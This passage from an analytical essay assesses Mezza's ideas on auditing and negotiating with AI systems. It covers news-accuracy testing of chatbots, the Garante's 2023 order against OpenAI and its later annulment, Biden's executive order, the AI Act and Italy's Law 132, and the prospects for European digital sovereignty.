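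### Can journalists audit a closed system?

Most of the leading AI companies don't disclose their training data or their models' weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ruben Razzante, who teaches information law, told a 2024 conference that AI is structurally opaque and copies from databases by unknown criteria (VareseNews, 2024). He is right about the opacity but mostly wrong about the copying, since a language model generates its text piece by piece. Many chatbots now search the web and link to pages, but a link does not prove that the page supports the answer or show why the model used that page rather than another.

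Journalists can still do a useful part of the job Mezza describes without seeing a closed system's weights, by testing its answers, as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* shows. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the study in 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, including RAI, graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Companies have since replaced the versions tested, so the figures do not describe the current products.

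Such tests have limits. Suppose a newsroom checks a random sample of 300 summaries and finds no serious errors. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of checks, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. A site that publishes 200 summaries a day could still publish about two with serious errors daily. The company may also update the model, and the newsroom would then have to test it again.

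A newsroom can avoid the problem of updates by using a model with downloadable weights, because it can keep one version and run it on its own computers. Mezza ended the 2023 essay by welcoming the return of open source, citing work at Stanford. But reading through billions of weights does not reveal why a model chose one word over another, and many developers who release weights still withhold the training data. Journalists could certify that a particular version performed well on particular tasks, but not that it has no hidden slant, which is the assurance most important to Mezza's theory.

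The human side of the process is hard to document too. Puliafito tried to disclose how he had used AI in his article for The Fix. He used a personal assistant built on dozens of his own pieces to test ideas, find gaps in the argument and polish his English, but admitted he couldn't say exactly how many ways he had used it. If a conscientious journalist writing about disclosure can't give a full account, a complete log for every article is probably unrealistic.

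### Who would pay

Mezza doesn't say who should pay for certification, and newspapers have little money to spare. According to L'Indipendente's *Gedi in vendita redazioni di Repubblica e Stampa in rivolta* (2025), *la Repubblica* lost more than 191,000 readers in 2024, about 6 per cent, and losses were pushing its owner to sell. Bartoli and colleagues put income from licensing content to technology companies at only about 1 per cent of publishers' turnover. Savings from automation might cover some of the cost, but each hour of checking reduces them. According to an early study based on 134 interviews at 35 news organisations, summarised by ANSA (2024), productivity gains would not come immediately.

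AI companies could afford to pay, but a certifier who depends on their money has a reason to be lenient. Better licensing terms would be a cleaner source of funding, because the money would pay for articles and not for a favourable verdict. AGCOM took up part of this question in May 2026, when its *Delibera n. 127/26/CONS* (2026) set up a technical group on pluralism and copyright on platforms that use AI.

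In FNSI's *Editoria, Costante alla Camera* (2026), Costante proposes a state-funded "information bonus" to support the sector. Public money brings its own conflict of interest, and the arrangement Mezza proposed in a 2022 interview would make it worse. He argued that hybrid war makes journalism a strategic part of state security and takes away its neutrality, so journalism needs new institutions that protect its autonomy while linking it to permanent monitoring by public bodies. Readers would have good reason to doubt a certificate from journalists with that link, particularly for a system the government uses.

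Sharing the work would at least reduce the cost. The 22 broadcasters in the European study used the same questions and grading criteria, and a small newspaper could consult their results before choosing a model. It would still need a reporter who knows the council to check its own summaries of council meetings.

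## Regulation, bargaining and European technological sovereignty

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could make OpenAI change its practices, whereas a newsroom that finds errors in a chatbot's answers can only publish them. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' personal data and chats, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

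### The Garante's case against OpenAI

In *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023*, the Garante gave four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told users, or the people whose data it had collected for training, what it did with the data. It had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate.

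OpenAI's managers then met the Garante's board by video on 5 April and sent letters over the next two days asking it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. The company had to explain its training to users and non-users and let both object to the use of their data. It had to correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction was technically impossible, since a language model does not keep a person's details in an editable record. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or on a "legitimate interest" that it could defend. It also had to ask users their age. The other two, a plan for age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

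ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes a new information page that also covered people who had never used the service. The Garante had demanded a way to opt out of training "at least" for users in Italy, but OpenAI offered an opt-out form to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

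In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, identify a legal basis before training, inform people properly, check users' ages or run the campaign required in 2023. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the whole decision.

The court's reason was jurisdiction. Under European data protection law, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the host country's authority. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the case should have moved to Ireland, so she never considered whether OpenAI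 had broken the law. She noted that national authorities can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, so the ruling allows emergency action like that of March 2023.

### Why Mezza wanted more than the Garante

Mezza backed the Garante in April 2023 but was wrong about its powers. He wrote that only a self-serving reading could treat the decision as a diktat, because the authority had no coercive powers and had merely given OpenAI twenty days to state its intentions. In fact, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. Non-compliance could bring an administrative fine and, under Italian law, three months to two years in prison. The twenty days were OpenAI's deadline for reporting what it had done.

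Mezza also read his own theory into the Garante's order. In his account, the Garante had at last established that no company may combine and rework people's data without their knowledge, and OpenAI was using those data to compile something like a medical record on every user. The Garante did not mention profiling in any of its four grounds for the order.

This reading explains why he wanted to extend the principle to social platforms and search engines. They combine data constantly, and he thought search engines such as Bing and Google were becoming "engines of creation". The argument fits them better than it did ChatGPT in 2023, but regulators had already begun to act on it through competition law. In 2019 Germany's competition authority told Facebook to stop combining data from different sources without users' voluntary consent. Since 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has imposed a similar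 rule on the largest platforms.

Mezza's title, "The solitude of the Garante", refers to his belief that one country's privacy office could not civilise the digital world alone. He meant that other parts of society had to join in, not that the case belonged in Dublin. The Rome judgment still supports his conclusion, though for a different reason. But the events of April 2023 count against it, because the Garante alone won real concessions within a month. It succeeded because it could keep ChatGPT out of a large market. Mezza himself thinks a negotiator needs that kind of threat, but he overlooked this one because he believed the Garante had no such power.

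### Bargaining over a contract

Mezza proposes that law set general principles and that continuous negotiation adjust them and turn them into working rules, because digital systems respond to the small actions of millions of users faster than a parliament can. He wants journalists, doctors, lawyers, public bodies, researchers and universities to "reprogram" AI systems through the contracts that govern their use. He has not published a model contract, so the following example is an illustration.

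Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters from patients' records. The law protects health data and leaves medical decisions to a doctor. The doctors could then ask for terms that no general law would contain:

- The supplier does not train on the records and deletes its copies after each letter.
- The doctors write the standing instructions that the model receives, for example to put changes in medication first and to write "stopped the tablets because of nausea" instead of "non-compliant".
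- Before signing, the doctors check 200 drafts against the original records.
- The supplier announces each new version a month ahead, and the hospital can repeat the test and refuse the update.
- If the contract ends, the hospital keeps the instructions, the logs and the test.

These terms would give doctors a say over vocabulary, which Mezza cares about most. But they would not reprogram the model in any deep sense, because its weights would stay the same.

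A hospital on its own would also struggle to get them. If it pays €20 a month for each of 1,000 doctors, the contract is worth €240,000 a year, which a large AI company can easily do without. Twenty such hospitals buying together would spend €4.8 million a year and could share the testing, but they would still have little leverage without another supplier to switch to. MicroMega's *Sovranità tecnologica* argues that most public administrations would have difficulty operating without systems from companies such as Microsoft and Google.

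Patients would have no part in these negotiations. Doctors might reasonably bargain for faster letters and less legal liability, while a patient would prefer to wait longer for a letter that somebody had read twice. Mezza does not explain who would represent patients or the other people his negotiators serve.

### Biden's executive order

In November 2023 Mezza thought the US government agreed with him. Key4biz lists a 2 November column under his name, with the headline that President Biden is making platform owners negotiate AI with users and workers. Terzogiornale published a long article with the same argument, probably also by Mezza, though his byline there is unconfirmed.

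The article presents Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, as the first to name workers as a possible counterpart to the owners of digital technology, which even recent European rules had not done in detail. The order states that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it, and the data behind it. The article takes this to mean that AI is a common good in which users and owners have equal rights. It also interprets the order's demand for testing before use as giving the people affected a part in bargaining over research itself.

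The text of Biden's order gives the first claim some support. It stated that "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". But this meant bargaining with employers, and the order told the Labor Department to write principles and best practices that employers could choose to follow. The order did require any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to report to the government, including on its safety tests, but it did not require the company to negotiate with the model's users.

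The other two claims go well beyond the text. A sentence about whose principles AI reflects does not establish who owns AI, and the order left testing to developers and government agencies. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* took almost the opposite view, saying the order gave AI companies "the guardrails they asked for".

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Baldinelli, in *AI Regulation in the Biden and Trump Eras*, gives an example of what followed. Under Biden, the White House budget office told federal agencies to notify people likely to be affected when a service relied on AI. The guidance that replaced this requires agencies to list and report such uses but not to notify the individual. The Terzogiornale article had ended by giving social groups the job of turning Biden's principles into established practice, and they had less than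 fifteen months to do it before the order was revoked.

### The AI Act and Italy's Law 132

In April 2023 Mezza said that Europe was preparing a law that should constrain profiling, but that it would not be enough without negotiation. VareseNews's report of his February 2026 remarks on European sovereignty includes no comment on the AI Act, so his view of the finished law is unclear.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Scorza and Massimi (2025) explain in *AI Act* that it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from prohibited uses such as behavioural manipulation down to minimal risk. Scorza sat on the Garante's board when it negotiated with OpenAI. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were originally due to apply from August 2026.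 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The ban on manipulation is narrower than Mezza's fear that AI systems shift common sense. It applies only where manipulative or deceptive techniques substantially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It would almost certainly not cover a chatbot that always describes a tax as a burden.

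The act helps negotiators a little. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which a hospital could read before signing a contract. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, although this duty does not give workers a say in the system. Countries may also allow collective agreements that protect workers better.

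Italy's Law 132, in force since October 2025, covers several of the professions on Mezza's list. Doctors keep the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell their clients. Only judges may interpret the law and decide cases. Employers must tell workers when AI is in use. These rules protect professionals' role and give them duties, but they don't give them a right to negotiate with AI suppliers.

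One clause comes closer to what Mezza wants by directing public purchasing towards suppliers that process strategic data in Italian data centres and are transparent about how they train their models. Twenty hospitals could base a joint tender on it. Faini (2025), in *Umanesimo digitale e sovranità regolatoria*, discusses the European and Italian laws as a form of "regulatory sovereignty". Such power depends on companies wanting access to the market, as OpenAI did in April 2023.

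### Data as common goods and cities as negotiators

By 2026 Mezza was talking about sovereignty as well as bargaining. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or community to decide how its data, computing and AI systems are run. In the February talk that VareseNews reported, he asked where his data went, and said that data are common goods that nobody has the right to privatise. He said Europe should build something more distributed and horizontal instead of a new Silicon Valley, because "that match is lost". He also said that cities and local areas, as well as states, could negotiate with the computing giants, starting with transparent data management and a duty to make data traceable.

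Where data is stored matters less than Mezza's question implies, because control of the technology counts too. Pescapè, a professor at Mezza's university, makes this point in *Sovranità digitale, Pescapè*, an article by the journalist Federica Meta (2026). Under a 2018 American law, for instance, US authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data it holds in Milan.

Calling data common goods also creates a difficulty over who may decide on their use, which Mezza does not address. Overuse is not the main concern, as it is with a shared pasture, because copying a data set does not use it up. The Garante's case rested on individual rights, such as each person's right to object, but a city that holds data as a common good can presumably agree to a use that some residents would refuse. Residents might accept that for data on bus journeys, but many would not for psychiatric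 records.

Cities have won such negotiations when they controlled something the company needed. London, one of Mezza's precedents, licenses Uber. Barcelona's contract with Vodafone required the company to give the city machine-readable data every month. Cities have less leverage over chatbot companies, which don't need a city licence or space on the streets to operate.

*Sovranità digitale, corsa all'Ai di Stato* (Licata, 2026) describes AI as a matter of semiconductors, generators and connectivity as well as software. Data centres need land, electricity and planning permission, so a town that hosts one could ask for computing time for its schools or hospital in return. This is probably the best leverage local governments have, but it is limited because people in Milan can use a model that runs in Ireland.

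### Can Europe work without a Silicon Valley?

Some Italian executives share Mezza's view that Europe can't catch up. In Zazoom's *IA Bernabè Techvisory* (2026), Bernabè of Techvisory says that neither Europe nor Italy can currently replicate the AI industry built in the United States and partly in China. The recommendation in the headline is to develop skills to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers.

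Comparisons of computing capacity support Mezza's argument. Leonardo, the Cineca consortium's supercomputer near Bologna, has nearly 14,000 Nvidia graphics chips, and JUPITER in Germany, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 newer ones. Researchers from many fields share both machines. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a single site in Memphis with 100,000 chips and used it for its own models. The EU now plans "gigafactories" of about that size.

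The gap also shows in the models. Researchers at Sapienza University in Rome trained Minerva, an Italian and English model with 7 billion weights, on about 2.5 trillion words and pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each word or piece of a word, which gives about 10^23 for Minerva. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was roughly a thousand times higher. This kind of shortfall matters because larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable.

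Europe has one company that competes on scale. Mistral, which three former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded in Paris in 2023, has made open-weight models part of its strategy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In October 2026 it released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, The Next Web reported. Anyone may download such a model, but running it at one byte per weight takes 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, or at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. A hospital group could afford that, but a village council could not. Mistral's smaller models, with around 24 billion weights, fit on a single chip.

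Public projects are closer to Mezza's distributed model. Business24 describes OpenEuroLLM as a consortium of 20 organisations, including Cineca, that is building open models for public bodies and companies to adapt. When the project began in early 2025, Il Foglio wrote that Europe was clearly behind, though Cineca's Sanzio Bassini thought it could still compete. The project's budget of €37.4 million is small for an industry that spends billions on data centres.

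Most institutions don't need to train a model from scratch, which is the best reply to the objection about scale. Suppose the hospitals have 100,000 old discharge letters of about 500 words each, or some 50 million words. By the same rule of thumb, training an existing model of Minerva's size further on those letters takes about one fifty-thousandth of the calculations that Minerva required. One modern chip could do it in an afternoon. Because a model can memorise and repeat its training text, the hospitals would first have to remove patients' details, which would take much longer.

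Engineers can reduce the work further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a few added ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million, one common version of this method trains only 65,536 added weights, about 0.4 per cent as many. Researchers at the University of Bari used this method to adapt Meta's Llama to Italian and called the result LLaMAntino.

Adapting an existing model still leaves the user dependent on its developer, as Mezza's own example shows. The Stanford work he cited in 2023 was Alpaca, a model researchers made for less than $600. They started with a Llama model that Meta had trained at far greater expense, then trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The low-cost alternative to Silicon Valley therefore relied on models from two Silicon Valley companies. An Italian hospital that adapts a foreign model today likewise inherits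 choices its developer made, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

That dependence is still less of a problem than dependence on a subscription. The supplier of an open-weight model can't read the letters or withdraw a copy the hospital has already downloaded. The hospital can also use the copy as a fallback when it bargains with OpenAI or Google, even if it prefers their better models. Mezza's distributed Europe looks feasible for routine tasks such as summaries and letters, where a small model may do well enough.

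Bargaining looks much less feasible for public opinion, which worries Mezza most. Doctors can choose the wording of a discharge letter, but no hospital contract covers what ChatGPT tells a patient who asks at home what the letter means.
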